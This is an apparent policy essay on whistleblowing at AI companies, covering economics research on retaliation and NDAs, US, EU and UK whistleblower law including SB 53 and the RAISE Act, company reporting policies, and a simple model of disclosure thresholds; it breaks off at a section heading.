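People who kept quiet are not very reliable about their reasons, so economists look for events that changed how risky it was to speak up but left the rest of the job roughly the same. If reports rise when speaking up becomes less risky, the risk had been deterring some people. Nobody seems to have studied an AI company this way. The best studies come from other American industries, where states change their employment laws at different times, so researchers can compare states.

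### When dismissal costs less

In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used changes in unemployment benefits to study whether fear of dismissal reduces reporting. Americans who lose their jobs can usually claim weekly payments for some months, and the amount depends on the state. If a state raises it sharply, workers there lose less income when they are fired. The increase doesn't make their workplaces more dangerous or give them any new right to complain, so if they then send more complaints to the safety regulator, the most likely reason is that they have less to fear.

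Workers did send more complaints after large increases in benefits. The rise came mainly from companies where retaliation was more likely, which Heese and Pérez-Cavazos judged by poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. This pattern helps to rule out some other explanations, such as that workers who feared dismissal less also took less care and so created new hazards to complain about. One would expect that at well-run companies too.

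Violations and penalties also rose after the benefit increases, so some of the complaints that workers had been holding back were apparently about real breaches. Reporting a problem to a regulator who then confirms it is a very clear case of warranted disclosure. The extra complaints may still have been less well founded than the usual ones, since a worker with less to lose might complain about trifles. The rise in violations doesn't rule this out, because a regulator who follows up more complaints will generally find more violations even if a larger share of the complaints lead nowhere.

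*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) examines the reverse case. In 2013 North Carolina, whose unemployment fund was close to insolvency, cut the maximum a worker could collect in regular unemployment benefits from about $14,000 to $7,000. The paper studies the sexual harassment charges that workers there filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination.

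In the model, a benefit cut makes each victim less willing to file a charge, because she would lose more if she were dismissed. Milder and less clear-cut cases should then drop out, and the agency should find merit in a larger share of those that remain. After the cut, that share rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to other states. Suppose it rose from 22% to 29%, and everyone with a case the agency would uphold still filed. The 22 upheld charges in every 100 before the cut would then make up 29% of charges after it, so the total would fall from 100 to about 76.

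On those assumptions, none of the lost charges would have succeeded. But the agency's standard is high, and a charge that falls short of it can still describe real harassment. Some victims with strong cases probably gave up too. Another weakness of the method is that managers may behave worse towards staff who can't afford to leave, which would raise the share of strong cases even if nobody kept quiet.

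Workers also stay away from regulators for reasons other than fear. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has issued press releases about penalized companies only when their penalties exceeded a set amount. *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compared cases on either side of that cutoff. A press release increased tips from nearby workplaces in the same industry by about 15% over the next six months, and then the effect faded.

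The press releases offered no new protection or reward. Workers could learn from them what counts as a violation, how to report one, and that the agency acts on reports. Only tips about the same kind of problem increased. The extra tips were useful, because inspections rose by about 14% and the violations inspectors found rose by 21%. But the increase in tips appeared mainly in states with strong unions, where Heese and Leonelli expect workers to fear retaliation less. Information seems to do little to increase reporting among workers who still fear retaliation, though unions may also have helped to spread the news.

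A ban on retaliatory dismissal can also make a difference. Most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but many states have made an exception for workers who blow the whistle or claim compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted this exception, and that its spread explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. It is unclear how much of this came from whistleblowing, because an employer who can't scare workers out of claiming compensation has a reason to prevent injuries even if nobody blows the whistle.

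### After three states narrowed NDAs

The best evidence on gag clauses comes from California, New Jersey and Illinois, which began in 2019 to stop companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously. Negative information in the reviews increased after the laws took effect, particularly in industries where NDAs are common, as one would expect if NDAs had been keeping people quiet.

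The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the institute where Sojourner works, reports that mentions of harassment rose by 24% and that the section of reviews on an employer's bad points grew about 8% longer. The section on good points stayed the same length, so people were not simply writing more. The average rating fell by about 6%, which would take a company from 3.5 stars to 3.3. Most of that fall was at companies that already had low ratings, so NDAs had apparently inflated the ratings of the worst employers most.

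If the laws caused the whole rise in mentions of harassment, then about 19% of current mentions (24 in every 124) would not have been written before. That is a large share for a website where reviewers were already anonymous. The true share is probably larger, because some workers will not have heard of the laws and others will not have trusted them. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests that they felt safer.

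The NDAs may account for only part of this, since Sockin and colleagues point out that the same laws strengthened protection against retaliation. The laws also followed the #MeToo movement, which made harassment easier to discuss everywhere. Comparing industries where NDAs are common with those where they are rare removes some of the movement's influence, but perhaps not all. No one checks whether the reviews are true, and the laws also make it easier for bitter critics to post unfair ones. In a 2022 version of the study, Sockin and colleagues found that work-related complaints to federal agencies rose too. That is more reassuring, because a complaint takes more effort than a review and officials can investigate it.

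*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that the business press published more about companies after states weakened NDAs related to misconduct, especially about legal trouble and social responsibility. The articles were more negative, and the stock market reacted more strongly to them. Investors rarely react to what they already know, so employees were probably giving journalists new information rather than just complaining. The increase came mainly from companies with large workforces and a lot of press attention, and leading AI companies meet at least the second condition.

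Employers may also behave better if they expect their staff to talk. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that employers filled vacancies faster. If that result holds up, a count of suppressed disclosures understates the harm that gag clauses do, because some of the problems would never have arisen without the clauses.

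The noncompete research did not settle how much contracts suppress speech, as opposed to job changes. These studies come closer to an answer, but in all of them a state limited the clauses by law, usually with some publicity. A company's promise not to enforce a clause, like Google's, would probably free fewer people to speak.

### What happened to people who spoke up

The remaining evidence is descriptive. It shows how often people stay silent or what happens to those who speak up, but not what people would have done if speaking had been safer.

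Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed workers in American shops and restaurants, so their figures include people who never complained. About 38% of the workers had experienced a violation of labour law, mostly serious ones such as pay below the minimum wage. Of those, 26.5% complained to anyone, usually a manager, and 1.4% complained to a state or federal agency. Weil and colleagues attribute these low rates partly to fear of retaliation, and found that union members complained to the government at eight times the rate. The gap is even wider for harassment. By Dahl and Knepper's figures, at least 1 in 28 US workers is harassed each year and 1 in 11,000 files a federal charge, or roughly one charge for every 400 victims.

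Not all of this silence is due to fear. A waiter owed $40 may reasonably decide that a complaint isn't worth an afternoon. Still, most of these workers had a legal right to report and an agency to report to, and almost none reported.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who exposed it. Employees brought 27 of the cases to light, and in ten of those the employee stayed unnamed. In 14 of the 17 cases with a named employee (82%), that person reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

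Some whistleblowers suffered for many years after reporting. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved to five towns in the next decade, though he eventually received a large share, possibly all, of a $70 million reward. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of Time magazine for his warnings but said that, given the choice again, he wouldn't have spoken up.

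The 82% is an imperfect measure of retaliation, however. It includes a chief executive who resigned after making his company admit its problems and was running another company within a year, and a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month sentence. It leaves out the finance chief of JDN Realty, who won $2.3 million in a wrongful dismissal suit. Even with these three reclassified, most of the named employees ended up worse off.

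It is hard to tell how representative the 17 cases are. Dyck and colleagues note that people who expected the heaviest losses presumably never came forward, so the known cases should understate the losses from speaking up. Press coverage may bias the sample in the opposite direction, because a reporter is more likely to learn the name of someone who has been dismissed and is suing. The sample also includes only frauds that came to light, so it omits any that stayed hidden because every employee kept quiet.

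Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to report fraud. Under US law, someone who reveals fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers, and many healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government. Of the frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management or board, employees revealed 41% in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The comparison included only 17 healthcare cases, but the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and how hierarchical the industry was. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards don't appear to have led to many baseless accusations.

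By contrast, they found no benefit from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that gave whistleblowers at listed companies new protection. Of the frauds that came to light, employees exposed 18% before the law and 13% after it. This is weak evidence that the protection failed, because employees exposed only five frauds after the law, and an unchanged share would have meant seven. The research on injuries covers many more workplaces and is a better guide to whether legal protection can work.

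Beri and Baker cover a wider range of wrongdoing, in 30 cases from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. The ranges reflect cases where the record is unclear.

At least 43% of the whistleblowers, and perhaps as many as 83%, feared retaliation. Two other deterrents were about as common, with at least 40% doubting that anyone would act on their report and at least 47% facing social pressure. So even if a company removed the threat of dismissal, many people would still have a reason to hesitate.

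All 30 cases come from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which probably skews the figures. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, and Beri and Baker think this is partly because named whistleblowers make better news stories. Retaliation may also make a better story, so the rate of retaliation among lesser-known whistleblowers could be much lower than 57%.

Leaving out employees who stayed silent distorts estimates of fear in the opposite direction, by making it look less common. Suppose 100 people discover wrongdoing and half of them fear retaliation. Ten of the fearful people speak up, as do 40 of the others. A study of only those 50 speakers would find that 20% had been afraid, and its readers might conclude that fear matters little, even though 80% of the people who kept quiet were afraid. The 43% figure likewise covers only people who spoke up, and the share who were afraid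 may well be higher among those who stayed silent.

### What carries over to AI companies

Shop assistants and hospital managers differ from AI researchers in several ways that affect how much a person risks by speaking up. The percentages above are therefore poor estimates for AI companies, but we can say whether each difference probably makes them too high or too low.

AI staff are richer, which should make them more willing to speak. North Carolina's cut took at most about $7,000 from a worker who lost her job, and that was apparently enough to change who filed a charge. A researcher with $2 million in savings would hardly notice losing that much, and she could live for years without a salary and pay her own lawyer.

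Sought-after AI researchers can also find other jobs more easily than most workers, so retaliation may deter them less. Dahl and Knepper found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, the chance that a harassment charge had merit rose by 0.5–0.7%, which suggests that people report less readily when other jobs are scarce. A rival may hire a researcher whom another company has dismissed, as Anthropic did with Izmailov. Recruiters and junior policy analysts are much less able to rely on such offers.

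Equity makes silence more likely. An AI researcher can lose unvested shares worth far more than unemployment benefits, and the research on stock options suggests that ownership can discourage reporting even without a threat. Much of what makes AI staff rich is equity, so being rich doesn't necessarily make them less afraid of dismissal. Someone with $5 million in cash and $500,000 in unvested shares can afford to be dismissed, whereas someone with $100,000 in cash and $3 million in unvested shares may fear it more than most people on an ordinary salary.

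The industry's small size probably discourages reporting too. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an employee who loses the trust of two or three of them can be shut out of much of the field. Many of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' cases had to move to another industry. An accountant can do that and stay in the same profession, but a specialist in testing advanced AI models would no longer be able to use most of her skills. Beri and Baker also expect harsher social consequences in a close-knit industry, and recommend larger rewards for AI whistleblowers partly for that reason. Staying anonymous is also harder for AI employees than for a Glassdoor reviewer at a big retailer, who is one of thousands of workers.

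Finally, AI employees often worry about conduct that breaks no law, which should also make them less likely to report it. Safety complaints, harassment charges and fraud cases all involve rules that an official can enforce, and the state laws on NDAs only freed people to talk about unlawful conduct. If the evaluator's company has published a misleading but lawful summary of her test, those laws may not release her from her NDA, and an agency may have no power to act on what she tells it. She would then be taking much the same risk as a worker who reports a crime, with less protection and a smaller chance that anything will change.

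The lack of clear rules also makes her silence harder to interpret. When OSHA receives a complaint about a missing guard rail, an inspector can check, and researchers can later count how many complaints were justified. Nobody yet does this for warnings about AI models. Even if a new protection doubled the number of warnings from AI companies, it would take much more work to find out how many the public had needed to hear.

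## What do the law and company policies now protect?

No general federal law in the United States stops a private company from dismissing someone who reports a danger. Employees have to rely on state laws, federal laws for particular industries such as railways and food, and court decisions that are hard to predict, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. These protections reduce the personal harm an employee risks by disclosing, but each covers only certain people, concerns and recipients. If an employee's disclosure isn't covered, her company may be free to dismiss her even when her report is accurate and useful.

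### Dangers that break no law

Most people who work on the leading AI models are in California, whose general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry. But the law protects them only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, so it does not help the evaluator if she tells an agency about weak safeguards that no law prohibits.

SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. Its whistleblower section (reproduced by FindLaw) forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to show that anyone broke the law.

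SB 53 also made some previously lawful conduct illegal. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can report a breach of these duties under the general law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can for the first time correct such false or misleading statements, but only by telling the authorities. This might well help the evaluator, whose company published a misleading summary of her test.

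Her difficulty would be the definition of catastrophic risk, which in FindLaw's text means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. In the similar case that Bullock and Arnold describe, staff expect cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. That is far below $1 billion, so protection could depend on whether the attacks would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, for example by cutting power to a hospital.

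Criminals would presumably also be telling the model what to attack, and the Institute for Law & AI interprets SB 53 as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large. A lawyer could answer that someone who types one instruction and lets the model do the rest is not meaningfully overseeing it, but the evaluator would have to risk her job on a court agreeing.

She would also have to work for a company covered by SB 53, which applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026 the institute could identify only two, OpenAI and xAI, from public information. Others may have qualified since, but their employees may not know that the law covers them.

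New York has a much lower threshold. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity behind it is legal, according to the notice Columbia University gives its staff. Illinois has a similar rule. An evaluator in a New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

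New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, adds little to this. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who report a breach should be able to rely on section 740. Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident. The state office must review developers' incident reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

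The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a standard close to New York's to AI workers nationwide. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner says his memo to OpenAI's board covered. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version. None of these appears to have become law by early December, when Congress was still debating the defence bill.

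A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so weak safeguards that are legal in most of the United States may be illegal in Europe. Transformer reported that the EU opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. An evaluator in San Francisco could send a report there, but the directive probably would not protect her if her American employer dismissed her for it.

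In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one is breaking the law.

| | Who can use it | Lawful dangers | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's general law** | Employees | No | Government agencies; managers and colleagues with power to act |
| **SB 53** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks only | Attorney general; federal authorities; managers; some colleagues |
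| **New York, section 740** | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Yes | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force)** | AI employees; contractors too in the defence bill version | Yes | Government officials; people inside the company |
| **EU directive** | Workers, contractors, former staff | No, but the AI Act makes more dangers illegal | The company; authorities; the public in some cases |
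| **UK, 1996 Act** | Employees and other workers | Yes, for health and safety | The employer; regulators; the press in some cases |

### Contractors, former staff and outside evaluators

It is unclear how many people at an AI company are "covered employees" under SB 53. The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include thefts of model weights that cause a loss of property, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might include only the team that handles catastrophic risk. An engineer who is not covered but hears about the evaluator's results over lunch would be protected only if she reported something illegal.

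Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law protects contractors, although AI companies often use contractors to attack models in tests and evaluate the models' safety. A court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company for years as an employee, but a tester hired for a few weeks could hardly count on that. SB 53 doesn't protect staff of outside evaluation organisations either, even if they are helping a government investigation. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI from outside the company and took his concerns to the board. Someone in his position would probably still have no claim.

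Former employees are better protected in New York, where the law's definition of an employee includes them and individual independent contractors (Justia, *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition*, 2022). SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, though a company can still sue them or exclude them from a tender offer. SB 53 doesn't mention equity either, so a court would have to decide whether excluding a critic from a tender offer counts as retaliation.

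The EU directive also protects a whistleblower's relatives. The institute argues that California should have done the same, because both partners in a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area. An employee may keep quiet to protect her husband's job even if she is willing to lose her own.

### Where a report can go

SB 53 does not expressly protect disclosure to the public, even when the danger is imminent. It also does not protect talking to an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals. The federal bill would also leave out reports to the media and watchdog groups.

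The authorities that employees are allowed to report to may not be able to do much about a danger that breaks no law. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Companies report their own safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but under SB 53 employees can't report a lawful catastrophic risk to that office.

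New York also requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body, according to Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025). This gives the company a chance to correct her mistakes or fix the problem, which should prevent some harmful disclosures. But it also gives the company a reason to suspect her if an agency later gets in touch.

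SB 53 gives more protection to reports made inside the company. A large developer must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and update them every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a report. These rules should make it harder for a manager to suppress the evaluator's concern. But the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote a report.

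An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim if the company identifies and dismisses her, even though she used the channel properly.

### Contracts that forbid reporting

A right to report is much less useful to an employee who believes she has signed it away. Under SB 53, a developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the permitted recipients, or from reporting a crime under the general law. As introduced, the bill banned company rules and policies that prevent protected reports but did not mention contracts. The Institute for Law & AI criticised this omission because an individual NDA might have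 escaped the ban.

The federal bill would make such contracts unenforceable nationwide. That would help, but research on noncompetes suggests that people often obey terms that no court would uphold. A regulator who penalises companies merely for including such terms can get them removed from contracts, so that employees never read them.

The SEC has taken action against companies over restrictive employee agreements under Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding reports of securities violations to the SEC. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any SEC whistleblower reward. The same month, the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million over agreements that barred staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. The Monolith case is the closer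 precedent for the 2024 complaint about OpenAI, and shows that the rule applies to companies not listed on a stock exchange.

The rule now deters companies less than it did. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, says the SEC has given less priority to enforcing it under the current administration. The rule also applies only to securities violations, and an unsafe model is not by itself a securities violation. If the evaluator's company misled its investors as well as the public about her test, she might have a violation to report to the SEC.

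Trade-secret law creates a separate risk. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the evaluator gives the attorney general her full test record to show a danger that breaks no law, that immunity may not apply, and her company could threaten to sue. A court might well treat such a lawsuit as retaliation under SB 53, but she would still need a lawyer.

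In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any agreement that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. DeepMind's London staff can therefore report a danger to a regulator despite the lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts. The Act gives much less protection to a former researcher who wants to write a critical article, because it protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions.

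The British government will limit nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) about harassment earlier than planned, but the limits will not cover warnings about AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 24 November 2026 (*Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*) that, from January, employers will not be able to use new NDAs to silence workers who experience or see harassment, and that victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone. Ministers plan to set out next year how they will extend the harassment rule to freelancers. The UK government's *non disclosure agreements factsheet* says the changes will not affect NDAs that protect commercially sensitive information.

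Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a lecture that week by Wynn-Williams, whom Meta has barred from promoting her memoir. She asked the government to extend the ban to existing agreements and argued that AI insiders need to be able to sound the alarm.

### What an employee can win

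SB 53 lets a covered employee sue a developer that retaliates against her, and the court can award her legal fees. As under California's general law, once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether refusing it would deter her colleagues from reporting.

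California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer, a $10,000 fine is 0.002% of that revenue. Damages in a private lawsuit could be far larger, especially if a court counted lost equity, so the law's deterrent effect depends mainly on whether employees are willing to sue.

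The SEC pays people for useful reports, but SB 53 does not. If a tip to the SEC leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who reported can receive 10–30% of the money collected. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. That could compensate an employee for losing her career, but few can count on it, because a report that leads to no penalty earns nothing and awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

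### Company policies

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the SEC complaint. Transformer criticises the policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports to the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. In December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, though no comparable scandal had prompted it.

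The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers about their policies in 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. The other four said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, and that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers without asking permission. Their answers differed on what staff could report and to whom.

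| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy public at the time** | Yes | No | No | Code of conduct only |
| **Covers safety concerns that break no rule** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Covers misleading statements about AI** | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| **Anonymous reports** | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, no technical protection specified | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection |
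| **Protects reports to outsiders** | "Full" | To regulators only | "Full" | "Full" |

The companies described their own policies, and "full" seems to overstate the protection. The question gave accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outside recipients. OpenAI chose "full" but added that its policy specifically protects reports to agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". An employee who relied on that answer and called a newspaper could be in serious trouble.

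The evaluator's complaint about weak safeguards would count as a credible safety concern under OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI did not include misleading statements among the topics it said the policy explicitly covered. Under xAI's policy, she would have to argue that the weak safeguards or the misleading statements were illegal.

Three companies told the institute that their legal and human resources departments receive reports, and two of them also named board members and an external third party. Two of the companies that answered a question on deadlines had none. Another promised a final outcome within 90 days and said that employees could go to regulators if it missed a deadline. Without a deadline, an employee can't easily tell whether her company is still investigating or has dropped the matter.

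Employees also can't look up how earlier reports turned out. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for more openness that predates Anthropic's publication, reports that none of the six companies rated had published the results of its whistleblowing system. It cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published such statistics. SB 53's quarterly reports won't give employees this information because they go to directors. Publishing only the number of reports would be ambiguous, since a low number could mean either that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to report them. It would be more useful to know how many people who made reports were still employed a year later.

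Some insiders expect retaliation that no policy is likely to catch. One told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on the whistleblowing process. That may be ordinary record-keeping, but it would discourage anyone who wanted to learn the rules discreetly.

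### What employers stand to lose

Employers have good reasons to want limits on which disclosures the law protects. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, companies could get their rivals' trade secrets by poaching staff, and would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosures could also help attackers, as publishing the evaluator's jailbreak would.

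SB 53, section 740 and the federal bill largely meet this concern, because they do not protect an employee who gives the information to a competitor or a newspaper. They do less to ensure that the authorities keep the information safe. SB 53 allows a report to any "federal authority" without defining the term, so the evaluator could lawfully send a working jailbreak to an office with no secure way to store it. A designated office with experience of sensitive AI information would be better for the company and for her. The RAISE Act at least exempts incident reports from New York's public records law.

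The EU and British laws protect employers less because they allow disclosure to the public in some circumstances. But an employee normally has to try other channels first or have a strong reason to skip them, and she can often warn the public without giving details that would help an attacker.

Employers may also worry that whistleblower laws will protect people who are bad at their jobs. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a danger first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. Under SB 53, if a court found that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company could still win by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A 65% likelihood would probably not be enough. Managers might then keep a weak engineer for longer than they should.

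The requirement of reasonable cause screens out invented dangers, and a company that recorded the engineer's poor work before she made her report should be able to prove its case. Small companies may find such records a burden, but a developer with $500 million in revenue can afford to keep them. Even a temporary court order does not stop a company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct. Section 740 is harder on employers in that more complaints will qualify, because "substantial and specific danger" is a looser test than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the employer usually hears about the problem before any agency does.

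## When do private costs cause more error than mistaken judgement?

Legal protection lowers the private cost of every disclosure it covers, including mistaken ones, so the value of a stronger law depends partly on how high that cost is without it. The unilateralist's curse makes a group of well-meaning insiders too quick to disclose, and private costs discourage them from disclosing. A small cost might therefore leave the group disclosing about the right amount, while a large one makes it disclose far too little. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the cost above which the group discloses too little.

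### Adding a private cost to the model

Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to the "winner's curse" in auctions. If several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high, so winners tend to overpay. In their model, each of N people likewise estimates V, the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if her estimate is above zero.

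One of their examples illustrates such an error. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

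This section adds a private cost to the model, which their paper does not do. The addition is only an illustration, and the resulting numbers are not estimates for any real company.

V is the value of a disclosure to the public, which is positive if the disclosure is warranted and negative if it is harmful. An employee who discloses bears a private cost c, and she gives the public good some weight w. She discloses only if w times her estimate of V exceeds c, so her estimate has to exceed a disclosure threshold k = c/w. The threshold rises if disclosure becomes more costly to her or if she cares less about strangers.

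For example, the evaluator with $3 million in shares expected that going to the press would cost her $150,000 on average. If she were willing to give up $1 to bring the public $100, she would go to the press only when she thought it would do more than $15 million of good. A confidential report would cost her $15,000 on average, so she would make one if she thought it would do more than $1.5 million of good.

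The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within σ of the truth. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

An employee stays silent if her estimate falls below k. Estimates centre on V, so k lies (k − V)/σ standard deviations above the centre, and the chance that she stays silent is Φ((k − V)/σ). If N employees judge independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is this number multiplied by itself N times. Therefore:

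Chance that someone discloses = 1 − Φ((k − V)/σ)^N

If k is zero, this is the same as Bostrom and colleagues' own formula.

### When five people know

Suppose five employees know a secret and σ is 1. Disclosing it would be either harmful (V = −1) or warranted (V = +1). Both cases are hard because V is only one standard deviation from zero. A single employee with no private cost would get either one wrong 16% of the time.

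| Disclosure threshold | Harmful disclosure happens | Warranted disclosure doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| **k = 0** | 58% | 0.01% |
| **k = 1** | 11% | 3% |
| **k = 1.14** | 8% | 5% |
| **k = 2** | 0.7% | 42% |

With no private cost, the group makes almost every warranted disclosure but also most of the harmful ones. A threshold of 1 prevents most of the harmful disclosures and few of the warranted ones. At a threshold of 2, the group makes hardly any harmful disclosures but misses two in five warranted ones.

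If harmful and warranted cases are equally likely and the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about 1.14, though any value from 0.8 to 1.5 keeps the average error rate below 10%. Above about 1.2, underdisclosure becomes the more common error. Above about 2.26, the group makes more errors in total than it would if disclosure had no private cost.

The two errors may not be equally important. If failing to make a warranted disclosure is ten times as bad as making a harmful one, the best threshold falls to about 0.7. If making a harmful disclosure is ten times as bad, the best threshold rises to about 1.7. A threshold of 2 is too high in both cases, and would be best only if a harmful disclosure were about 27 times as bad as failing to make a warranted one. That could be true of disclosing instructions for making a biological weapon, but it is hard to believe of disclosing a misreported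 safety test.

Caution can raise the threshold for disclosure, as private costs do. Employees who face no private cost could reach a threshold of 1.14 by being cautious, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. The same advice causes problems when employees already face a high private cost. If fear for their jobs has put all five at a threshold of 2, and each then adds 1.14 out of caution, they will miss 92% of warranted disclosures.

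Much also depends on how well employees judge. If σ is 0.5, so that their errors are half as large, employees with no private cost (a threshold of zero) make only 11% of possible harmful disclosures, so they need little deterrence. A threshold of 2 would prevent 89% of warranted disclosures. If σ is 2, employees with no private cost make 84% of possible harmful disclosures. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts this to 29% but also prevents 16% of warranted ones.

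Nobody has measured σ at an AI company. Insiders expressed self-doubt in the survey The Cognitive Revolution discussed, which suggests that σ isn't small. But people who know their judgement is poor may be slower to act on it, whereas the model assumes that everyone takes her own estimate at face value.

### How many people know the secret

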